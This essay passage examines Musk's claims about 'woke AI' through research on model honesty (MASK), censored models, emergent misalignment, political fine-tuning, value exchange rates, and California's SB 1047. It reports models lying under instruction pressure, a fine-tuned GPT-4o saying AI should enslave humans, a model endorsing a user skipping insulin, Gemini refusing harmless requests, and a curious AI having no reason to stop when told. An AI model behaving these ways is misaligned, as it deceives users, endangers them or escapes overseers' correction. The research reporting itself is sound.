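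Evasion probably explains part of the difference. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or shown no settled belief in at least 27% of them. Training a model to decline awkward requests may make it lie less often on this test, which is the opposite of what step 2 suggests.

Musk's phrase "truth-seeking" covers both knowing the truth and telling it, but MASK shows that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87.3%) and less honest (−59.9%). A company could therefore build a model that knows a great deal about the universe and still misleads people when its instructions reward it for doing so. In these tests, the pressure to mislead usually came from what the person or company giving the instructions wanted and had little to do with political sensitivity.

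MASK, a test by Ren and colleagues, excludes questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated, so it leaves out most of what people mean by "woke". It would also miss political training so thorough that the model gave the same false answer to every neutral question about a topic, because it would record an inaccurate belief rather than a lie.

Some developers do train models to say false things for political reasons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models that frequently refuse, deflect or make false claims about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have the knowledge and training suppresses it. The researchers wrote 90 questions on censored topics and tested ways of detecting falsehoods in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Asking a censored model to classify its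 own answers worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model to classify them. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes political censorship from safety refusals by moving a sensitive question to another country. An earlier model, Qwen 2.5, refused questions that were sensitive in China but answered similar ones about France.

So step 2 is true of some political training. To show that it is true of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, Musk would need cases in which they state something false that they otherwise get right. An answer that treats misgendering as worse than nuclear war is an absurd value judgement, not a factual error, so it belongs to the half of his argument about priorities.

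### How bad training spreads

Step 3 sounded far-fetched in 2022 because it was not obvious why a habit learned on one subject would affect a model's behaviour on others. It is now the best-supported part of the argument.

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The set consisted of 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. When the researchers then asked about unrelated matters, the model showed what is called emergent misalignment. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) recounts that the model asserted that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice, and that about 20% of its answers on unrelated matters were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning.

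Betley and colleagues also ran a control that kept the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The broad misalignment disappeared. Because the code was the same, the misalignment seems to have come from the implied character of an assistant that secretly harms its users.

Later work suggests that the effect isn't limited to one model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments that produced it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of models, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies from question to question and that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicts where it will appear.

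Hu and colleagues tested whether bad training makes a model lie, which is the important question for Musk's purposes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on wrong answers in one field and then gave it parts of the MASK honesty test. On one part, the model scored 38.0 after training on mistaken medical advice, compared with 55.1 after correct advice. Wrong mathematics lowered the score from 56.9 to 34.3. On another part, about disinformation, flawed code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but wrong mathematics did not reduce honesty.

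They also mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary training data. With 1% bad examples, honesty fell by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B relative to the original model, but by only 8% in Llama. On a second test of deception, Llama needed about 30% bad examples before it got clearly worse, and it scored better with 5% than with none. The models were small and the results were inconsistent, so the 1% figure is a warning but doesn't establish a threshold.

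*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found the same thing in a larger model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and cut its honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted the fine-tuned model's internal activity in the direction associated with honesty. Depending on the method, its honesty score rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, while its rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% or 20.8%. Musk said in May 2024 that "honesty is the best policy," but this model still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time after it had become more honest than the original.

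In 2023 Musk worried that training an AI to be good could backfire through the "Waluigi" problem, named after the villainous opposite of Nintendo's hero Luigi. The idea is that the training also teaches the model what being bad would look like, so a small push can make it bad. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi and that it had simply become anti-Nazi.

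Later research supports Musk slightly more than Alexander allowed. Models do contain something like a villain that training can bring out. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity, which it calls a "toxic persona", that training on bad examples in one narrow area strengthens. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text most closely associated with such patterns and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Artificially strengthening single patterns in healthy models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The villain seems to come mostly from fiction on the internet, and moral instruction is not needed to create it. OpenAI also found that a small amount of harmless further training, even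 on an unrelated subject, can reverse the misalignment.

### The closest test of "woke" training

These experiments all used bad advice or sabotaged code, not progressive opinions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (July 2026) comes much closer to testing Musk's claim. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 examples at a time. Each political set contained defensible, politely written answers on a single subject, with no slurs or conspiracy theories. An AI judge then scored how far the model's answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, had moved to the left or right.

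| Training set | Examples | Average shift on other subjects (+ left, − right) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace guidance with a DEI focus | 50 | +0.15 |

The experiment in the last row comes closest to testing "woke" training. Training the model on 50 answers about hiring, performance reviews and office conflict, written in the voice of a human resources consultant, moved it about 90% as far left as training it on 200 answers about left-wing economics. Some of its later answers were extreme, including an endorsement of "direct action" and disruption against fascists, with the claim that making their organising costly had always been central to resistance. Musk could fairly cite this as evidence that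 bland progressive material can change a model's answers on subjects far from those it was trained on.

He would have to accept the other rows as well. The model trained on right-leaning economics claimed, when asked about Black people, that remaining disparities mostly reflect skills and preferences. The one trained on right-leaning business advice said that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve". Graham and colleagues also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about" some group. A model trained to like country music and talk like a working-class conservative gave extreme answers 51% of the time, the right-leaning economics model did so 28% of the time, and the original model never did. If slanted training is dangerous, a company that trains its chatbot to be anti-woke runs the same risk. (Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 had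 a different immediate cause, in the instructions it was given.)

The most damaging training set in the paper consisted of false claims about food safety and contained no party politics. It made the model endorse almost any delusion, including a user's belief that blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes and that he could skip his insulin. The model's score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell to 0.10, from 0.74 for the original model. This supports Musk's argument about falsehood much better than his argument about political correctness.

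The political results call for caution. The effect was smaller in Google's open model Gemma 3, at +0.09 for left-leaning economics and −0.04 for right-leaning. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data, about half of the leftward shift remained and most of the rightward shift disappeared. Companies normally train on far more varied material than 50 questions about office life and use human feedback, which this study did not test. The AI judge may also have political leanings, although a multiple-choice version without a judge showed the same pattern.

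Most importantly, Graham and colleagues measured opinions, and a model whose opinions move left has not necessarily become dishonest or willing to kill. To test Musk's claim, researchers would have to train a model to make politically convenient statements that it can identify as false. They would also have to train some copies to refuse politely and others to state falsehoods convenient to the right. If only the copies trained on falsehoods then lied about other subjects, the cause would be the training to lie, whichever side the lies served. If the polite refusals did the same damage, Musk would have a much stronger case against content safeguards in general.

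### From an absurd answer to an extermination

Musk's misgendering example has some basis, because chatbots, including his own Grok, did give answers of this kind. In early 2024, according to the Daily Dot, one user got a reply from Grok that misgendering someone is never acceptable, "even in the face of global catastrophe", though others who asked got more nuanced replies. Grok may have learned this from other chatbots' output, since users had already seen it refer them to OpenAI.

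Such answers show that a model has learned "never do this" from ordinary cases and applies the rule where any sensible person would drop it. This defect is worth fixing before a model controls anything important, but it is far from a plan to eliminate humanity. The same model would normally also say that killing everyone is wrong. Musk's scenario requires a machine that gives one rule complete priority over everything else and has the power to enforce it.

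Under those assumptions, progressive goals are dangerous only in the way that any other goal is. Bostrom had already argued that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity in pursuit of almost any badly described goal, and Musk uses preventing misgendering as his example where someone else might use making paperclips. A machine whose only goal was to prevent crime could also decide to kill everyone, since that would end crime, and so could one whose only goal was to raise a company's profits.

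The fourth step has better evidence behind it, from another paper with Hendrycks' name on it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what models value by making them choose. They showed each model two possible states of the world and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Repeating this across 500 outcomes, and swapping the order of the options, gave them the probability that a model prefers one outcome, x, to another, y. They then gave every outcome a utility, or score, with an average μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the formula

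P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

fitted the choices as well as possible. Φ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, so equal scores give 50%. The larger the model, the better a single set of scores explained its choices.

The most widely quoted result concerns how models value lives from different countries. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, and used it to calculate how many lives from one country were worth one life from another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

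An example with invented numbers shows where a ratio like that comes from. Suppose a model's curve is ln N + 2.3 for N Japanese lives and ln N for N American lives. One Japanese life scores 2.3, because ln 1 is zero, and about 10 American lives score the same, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If both curves were five times flatter, at 0.2 ln N + 0.46 and 0.2 ln N, the ratio would still be about 10, because it depends only on the gap between the curves divided by their slope.

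Yet the two models behave very differently. If every score has a variance of 1, the first prefers one Japanese life to one American life about 95% of the time, and the second does so about 63% of the time. The second model would also save ten Americans over one American only 63% of the time. Because it hardly responds to numbers, its mild preference between countries produces a shocking exchange rate of ten to one. The ratio alone doesn't show whether a model strongly favors one country or barely responds to the number of lives.

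Critics have mostly attacked the forced choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o but added an option to express indifference, and the model then rated lives in 11 countries equally. The paper also found that trivial changes to a survey, such as reversing the order of the answers, often changed models' responses by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that, when asked directly for a preference, they chose a neutral option between 48.2% and 100% of the time if one was available.

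Mazeika and colleagues can reasonably defend forcing a model to choose: one that allocates ambulances can't answer "indifferent" when it has only one to send, so the way it breaks ties could matter. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports 97% consistency for the forced-choice method when the two options are swapped, but argues that a model's preferences change with the setting where it is used. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that asking for the same preferences in different forms can give answers that no single scale explains. Most likely, GPT-4o had a real leaning that appears when it has to choose, and the exchange rates make it look far more like a settled ranking of human worth than it is.

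Even the original results fit Musk's account poorly. Mazeika and colleagues found that most models cluster together politically, in line with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. But they suspected that large models' values converge mainly because of the internet text they all learn from, which would make the choices of San Francisco's safety teams less important. They also found that larger models were more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time, so the scores predict some of what a model says it would do. But nothing in the results suggests that a model would kill people to satisfy a minor preference.

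### Would a curious machine keep people?

Musk said in 2023 that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to ask "whose morality". He proposes making AI curious as a way around this problem.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Alexander says he feels "deep affection" for xAI's plan to build a curious AI and finds it creepy to build one culture's morality into a machine. But he points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well. Curiosity gives a researcher a reason to want access to something but no reason to treat it kindly. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn what it wanted and move on to another subject, or decide that scanning and simulating people was more efficient than keeping them alive.

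Musk could answer that a free civilisation produces more surprises than a laboratory, so a wise machine would leave people alone. This may be true for a while, but human survival would then depend on people remaining the most interesting use of the planet's resources. Anyone who thinks people matter whether or not they are interesting should want an AI that values them for their own sake too, which means programming some morality into it.

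Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI precisely this goal. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. An AI might learn to value complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, explore it for years, and later find that knowing everything is easiest if the solar system is empty. Every company faces this difficulty, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to recover from. Unlike a machine that follows orders, one whose overriding goal is to satisfy its curiosity has no particular reason to stop when people tell it to.

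Musk later added to the plan, saying that Grok's goals are to be "eternally curious to know the deeper truth" and to appreciate beauty, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats*. Appreciating beauty might give an AI another reason to spare people, but it raises the same question he asked about morality, because somebody has to decide what is beautiful.

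### Who decides what is true?

Many of the disputes behind the phrase "woke AI" are about which facts to mention, which words to use, and how much one harm matters compared with another. A model can take either side of these disputes without saying anything false. This limits the apparent advantage of truth over morality as a foundation for AI, which is that people can check facts such as the poverty rate in 2020.

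Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, told Zahn that Musk was right to see unreliable chatbots as a safety risk but probably wrong to tie this to political correctness. He said that anyone who wants to be believed about truth has to keep it separate from politics. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said more bluntly that by "truth" Musk meant "agrees with me". That is unfair to Musk's argument, which deserves an answer whoever makes it, but it does point to the practical problem that somebody has to tell the raters in human-feedback training which answers count as true.

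There is also no obvious neutral point to start from. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers they had written to be balanced, it moved to the right. They take this to mean that balanced material is to the right of where the model started. A progressive could reply that the researchers' idea of balance was itself slanted, and the experiment can't show which of them is correct.

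Mazeika and colleagues tried a different answer to Musk's question about whose morality to use. They drew up profiles from US census data, had an AI simulate a citizens' assembly of people with those profiles, and retrained a model towards the assembly's preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations it had not been trained on. The method depends on how well a model imitates the public, but it makes the choice of values explicit, so people can argue about whom the assembly should include. Even a company that promises only the truth has to choose its raters and write their instructions, as xAI had to do before releasing Grok.

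## 2023 to 2024: Grok's launch, Gemini's images and support for SB 1047

xAI announced Grok on 4 November 2023, two days after the Bletchley Park summit ended. The company promised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", in wording reproduced in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Launches X's AI Tool Grok, a 'Rebellious' Rival to ChatGPT*. It modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic science fiction novel, and gave it access to posts on X. Musk called it "based", according to PYMNTS's *Musk Unveils 'Spicy' and 'Rebellious' AI Chatbot Grok*. The word is online slang for someone who thinks independently and doesn't care who objects.

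*Elon Musk Announces Grok* (2023) pointed out that Musk was selling an AI with fewer guardrails than its competitors days after flying to Britain to talk about existential risk. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the guardrails xAI advertised leaving out were mostly content safeguards. Musk also shared a screenshot of Grok replying to a request for a cocaine recipe, and noted that the information was already online. That was a reasonable defence, and California's legislature later wrote a similar exception into SB 1047.

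### Grok leans left

xAI opened Grok to paying X subscribers in December, and some of them found that it gave progressive answers. David Rozado, a research scientist who studies the politics of language models, gave it the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of more than 60 questions. The test places people on two axes, from left to right on economics and from authoritarian to libertarian on social policy. Grok and ChatGPT both came out as left-leaning and libertarian, as reported in Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023), and Grok appeared to land further to the left.

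Musk replied that Rozado's chart "exaggerates the situation" but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Business Insider reported a second reply in which he said the test didn't seem accurate. He had some grounds for doubt, because the questionnaire offers no neutral answer between agreeing and disagreeing, the same weakness that critics of *Utility Engineering* saw in its forced choices. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) also warned of "many caveats", including some about the tests, but it quoted Rozado as saying that Grok's answers to political questions were clearly often left of centre.

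Rozado then gave 11 political tests to 24 models, including Grok and chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most models gave answers that the tests classified as left of centre, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. The lean appeared in models that developers had trained further on example answers, and in some cases on feedback, but not in the underlying models. That pattern would support Musk's suspicion that the later stages of training are responsible. But an underlying model often continues a question instead of answering it, so a score near the centre may only mean its answers were close to random.

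Grok also casts some doubt on the charge that other companies had made their chatbots lean left on purpose. Musk opposed that lean, controlled the company that made Grok and had advertised Grok as the opposite, but it leaned left anyway, perhaps because it had learned from other chatbots' output.

Musk's remedy was to have xAI adjust the model's politics, and his reply gave outsiders no way to measure when it had become neutral. Neutrality is a reasonable aim, but people who complain about woke AI object to this same power of companies to change a chatbot's opinions without showing how. Larger studies of Grok's slant followed from 2025.

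### What Gemini drew, and why

Google's failure was much easier to see. In early February 2024 it gave its chatbot, Gemini, a feature that could draw people. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), the results included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the feature apparently refused to draw white people. Google switched off images of people within three weeks.

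Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the faults of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted requests for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to return people of more than one ethnicity, because its users live all over the world. But the tuning did not allow for requests where a range of people would obviously be false, such as those about a particular historical setting. Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

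Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called completely unacceptable, according to Michigan Public (2024). He promised changes to the company's structure, guidelines and pre-launch testing.

Gemini's images were a better example for Musk than the one about misgendering and nuclear war, because a picture of a Black Nazi soldier misrepresents history, and it came from an attempt to make the product inclusive. If Raghavan's account is right, this was a mistake, not a lie. It still seems lopsided, since Google had worked to prevent one kind of error about race but had not checked for the opposite kind. But Raghavan also stressed that the app was separate from Google's underlying models, and a bad rule for choosing faces is little evidence of whether a model would help with a weapon or resist shutdown.

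Google was more open about its chatbot's failure than xAI had been in December. Leaders at both companies disowned their chatbot's politics, but Google withdrew the faulty feature and published an explanation.

### What SB 1047 required

On 7 February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). One of its co-sponsors was the Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The details below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text, which is the final version that went to the governor.

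The bill applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the cost thresholds would only rise with inflation.

This reached few companies, as a rough calculation shows. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. The run would take a company with 100,000 such chips 29 days and a university with 100 nearly 80 years.

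The duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of four things:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
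- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Under SB 1047, a model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so harm from a recipe already on the web, like the one Musk joked about, would not have counted.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for critical harm, what would make it shut the model down and how it could change the protocol. It had to publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request.

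The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep enough detail about its tests for others to repeat them. The developer would also have to take reasonable care to build safeguards, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would have to sign an annual statement, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a model being stolen or acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

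Employees could take their concerns to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, and the company could not stop them or retaliate. Contractors and unpaid advisers had the same protection, which would have covered someone in Hendrycks' position. The company also had to offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give each person who used it a monthly update on its response.

The attorney general could sue for damages or a court order. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations.

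### Was there anything in it about speech?

None of the bill's provisions dealt with offensive language, misinformation, bias or a model's political opinions. The table shows what came closest to those subjects in each part of the bill.

| Part of the bill | Purpose | Closest approach to speech, bias or politics |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Explains the benefits of AI and the threat of new weapons | None |
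| Covered models | Sets thresholds for computing power and cost | None |
| Critical harm | Defines the disasters to prevent | "Precise instructions" for a cyberattack |
| Developers' duties | Requires protocols, shutdown, tests, audits and incident reports | Companies must publish safety documents |
| Computing clusters | Makes operators identify customers who could train a covered model | None |
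| Enforcement | Lets the attorney general sue | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who report danger | Companies may not mislead people about their own protocols |
| Board of Frontier Models | Creates a nine-member board to approve regulations | Politicians appoint the members |
| CalCompute | Plans a public computing cluster for research | The words "ethical" and "equitable" |

"Equitable" is the word in SB 1047 most likely to alarm someone looking for DEI. It described a plan to give more researchers access to computers. The plan would take effect only if the legislature funded it, and it imposed no requirements on chatbots.

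A more careful critic would point out that the bill would have pressed companies to stop models from explaining how to make some weapons, though any such law involves some overlap between content safeguards and catastrophic risk. The fourth kind of critical harm was also open-ended, and regulations had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, whose mandate went well beyond catastrophes. A hostile regulator might have tried to use these provisions against political speech, but would have had to argue that the speech threatened public safety about as severely as a weapon that kills large numbers of people. The bill also called for guidance only on critical harms, not on harm in general.

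### The endorsement and the veto

Musk endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly voted. He called it a "tough call" that would upset some people, but said that, all things considered, California should probably pass the bill. He explained that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, as for any technology that could endanger the public. *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces the post. Musk's well-known warnings go back only to 2014, but ten years of them were enough to make the endorsement unsurprising.

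Musk did not mention woke AI in the post. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* described the measure in terms of safety tests and protection against cyberattacks, so readers of right-leaning business news could learn about an AI safety bill unrelated to censorship.

In later posts Musk called supporting the bill a "bitter pill" and said it "affects us too", because most of xAI's team worked in Palo Alto, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024). Wiener, the bill's author, was an unlikely ally. Six weeks earlier, Musk had said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas. He called the "final straw" a new California law that barred school districts from requiring staff to tell parents when a child changed gender identification. Wiener publicly replied that Musk had gained a great deal from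 the state's subsidies, as reported in KQED's *Elon Musk says he's moving SpaceX, X headquarters from California to Texas*. Musk's later support for SB 1047 suggests that he did not judge the bill by its author's cultural politics.

The disagreement over the bill also crossed party lines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, supported it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it and said it would essentially kill open-source AI (models that anyone can download and change). OpenAI, Meta, Marc Andreessen and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, and Google raised concerns.

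Anthropic had asked for changes to SB 1047, got many of them and then gave the bill cautious approval, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the governor that some aspects still seemed "concerning or ambiguous". Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged a veto of an earlier version because they thought it required too much foresight from companies, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. These opponents worried about innovation, open-source software and the difficulty of predicting misuse, not about censorship.

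Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. Wiener replied that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Fortune (2024) reported.

### The California laws he fought

Musk's social network was already suing California over a speech law, AB 587, when he asked the state to regulate AI companies. It later joined a case against another speech law. AB 587 required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and send the attorney general a report twice a year. Each company had to report whether its terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and the distribution of controlled substances. If they did, it had to provide the definitions, describe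 its policies and report how many posts it had flagged and acted on. Companies faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day for omissions or misstatements.

X Corp., which owned X, sued in September 2023. The trial judge refused to block the law, reasoning that it required companies only to disclose facts about their existing policies, not to adopt any. On 4 September 2024, nine days after Musk endorsed SB 1047, a federal appeals court disagreed. Writing for three judges, Smith (2024) held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that requiring reports on categories of content probably violated the First Amendment. The requirement forced companies to speak on particular subjects outside ordinary commerce, so it had to pass the strictest constitutional test, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to its purpose. The judges thought the law went further than its stated purpose of transparency required.

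California conceded in 2025 that AB 587 had violated the First Amendment, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025). The state agreed to pay X Corp. nearly $350,000 in legal fees, according to California Insider's *California and X Corp. Reach Settlement in First Amendment Dispute*. The settlement mainly removed the requirement for detailed reports on moderation and left other parts of the law in force.

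The second law, AB 2655, required platforms to remove deepfakes of political candidates close to an election if users reported them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). A deepfake is a realistic fake video, image or recording made with AI. Musk himself had shared a fake video of Kamala Harris during the 2024 campaign, as had supporters of Donald Trump. Newsom signed AB 2655 in September, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, and X Corp. joined a lawsuit against AB 2655 in November.

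Judge John Mendez ruled for X Corp. and the other challengers in August 2025, but he gave no opinion on the free speech arguments, which Musk cared about most. He relied instead on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, as reported in Colorado Politics' *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* (2025). He later blocked the law permanently, according to MLex's *California election deepfake law permanently blocked by US judge* (2025). He did discuss speech in another August decision, on AB 2839, a companion law that banned deceptive AI material in political messages before elections. He wrote that the state could not "preemptively sterilize political content", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

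Musk supported SB 1047 but opposed AB 587, though both bills required companies to publish their policies and report to the attorney general, with penalties for violations. But a company that defines "hate speech" or "disinformation" in a report to the state takes a side in a political argument, which it usually doesn't do by describing how it tests a model for help with nerve agents. X Corp. also left the duty to post terms of service out of its appeal, so by then it was no longer fighting every kind of disclosure. Musk's choices in California are consistent with a rule that the state may regulate AI to prevent mass death but may not decide which political speech is acceptable. They are the clearest case so far of him separating the two meanings of AI safety in practice, even though he was also saying in those months that woke AI could be deadly.

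### Why he supported the bill

The simplest explanation for Musk's support of SB 1047 is that the bill was consistent with his earlier views. Its auditors, incident reports and whistleblower protections would have served many of the functions of the regulator he had requested in 2017 and the referee he had proposed at Bletchley Park. The bill also addressed the kind of disaster he had been warning about since 2014.

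Musk's rivalry with OpenAI, which he was suing and which opposed the bill, may have made his endorsement more satisfying, but it doesn't explain why he would accept the same supervision himself. His critics could say that he wanted to burden OpenAI, and the whistleblower rules might have embarrassed it more than xAI, because several of its safety experts had recently left in dismay. But unlike the 2023 pause letter, the bill offered latecomers no advantage. It did not stop anybody from training a larger model, and it applied the same rules to every developer above the threshold. Writing protocols and hiring auditors would also have cost a smaller company a larger share of its budget, although xAI had raised $6 billion that May and could easily pay.

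Musk may also have given up little by endorsing the bill. Lokmat Times noted that xAI would have been subject to it despite his pledge to leave California. xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and once it trained a model there above the thresholds, it would have had to meet all the requirements described above, including a published protocol, a way to shut Grok down, documented tests before release, annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours. An executive would also have had to sign a yearly account of Grok's risks for the state. If a training run had cost $500 million, a first violation that caused serious harm could have brought a penalty of $50 million, and a later one $150 million. These obligations were substantial, but a company that already tested its models carefully would have found most of them manageable.

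Musk supported SB 1047 with a few posts, which annoyed some allies, such as Andreessen. X Corp. spent almost a year in court over AB 587 before it won its appeal, and then joined another case. The comparison is a little unfair, since a company can sue to stop a law but not to get one passed, and the speech laws put direct demands on X's business. Even so, Musk had the money to lobby or campaign for SB 1047 if he thought it might help prevent extinction. Consistency with his earlier warnings best explains why he backed the bill, and the ease of posting his support helps explain why he did so little.

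In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a less demanding bill that replaced most of SB 1047's mandates with disclosure. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, large developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, release a summary of their risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and California became the first state to directly regulate developers of the most powerful models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

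SB 53 again set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and xAI was one of the companies it was likely to affect. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three models that met the bill's tests of size and revenue, and named OpenAI and xAI as examples of their developers. Musk had called SB 1047 a bitter pill but supported it anyway, so he should have found SB 53 easier to support.

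Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) credits Musk with supporting SB 1047 but lists "No public stance" for xAI on SB 53 as of November 2025. It gives the same entry for New York's RAISE Act, another bill on the most powerful models, and for the proposal that Congress override state AI laws. xAI's silence doesn't show that it opposed SB 53, and it may have seen no need to comment on a bill that was likely to pass. But xAI had more reason than most companies to take a position, and it later went to court over other AI laws. Anthropic had been more hesitant than Musk about SB 1047, but it was the only developer of the most powerful models that the Assembly's analysis named among SB 53's supporters.

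## 2025: which of Musk's two concerns the Trump administration adopted

Ten weeks after Musk endorsed SB 1047, Donald Trump won the presidency with Musk's financial support. Some people who feared an AI catastrophe, including Max Tegmark, whose institute had written the 2023 pause letter, hoped Musk would raise this concern in the White House. In *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, Davies (2024) reported Tegmark's view that Republicans instinctively oppose regulation but that Musk had "put his money where his mouth was" in California. Tegmark thought much would depend on whether Trump listened to Musk or to opponents of regulation. When a moderator asked whether Musk could shape Trump's AI policy, Tegmark answered "I hope so" (Nextgov, *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation*, 2024).

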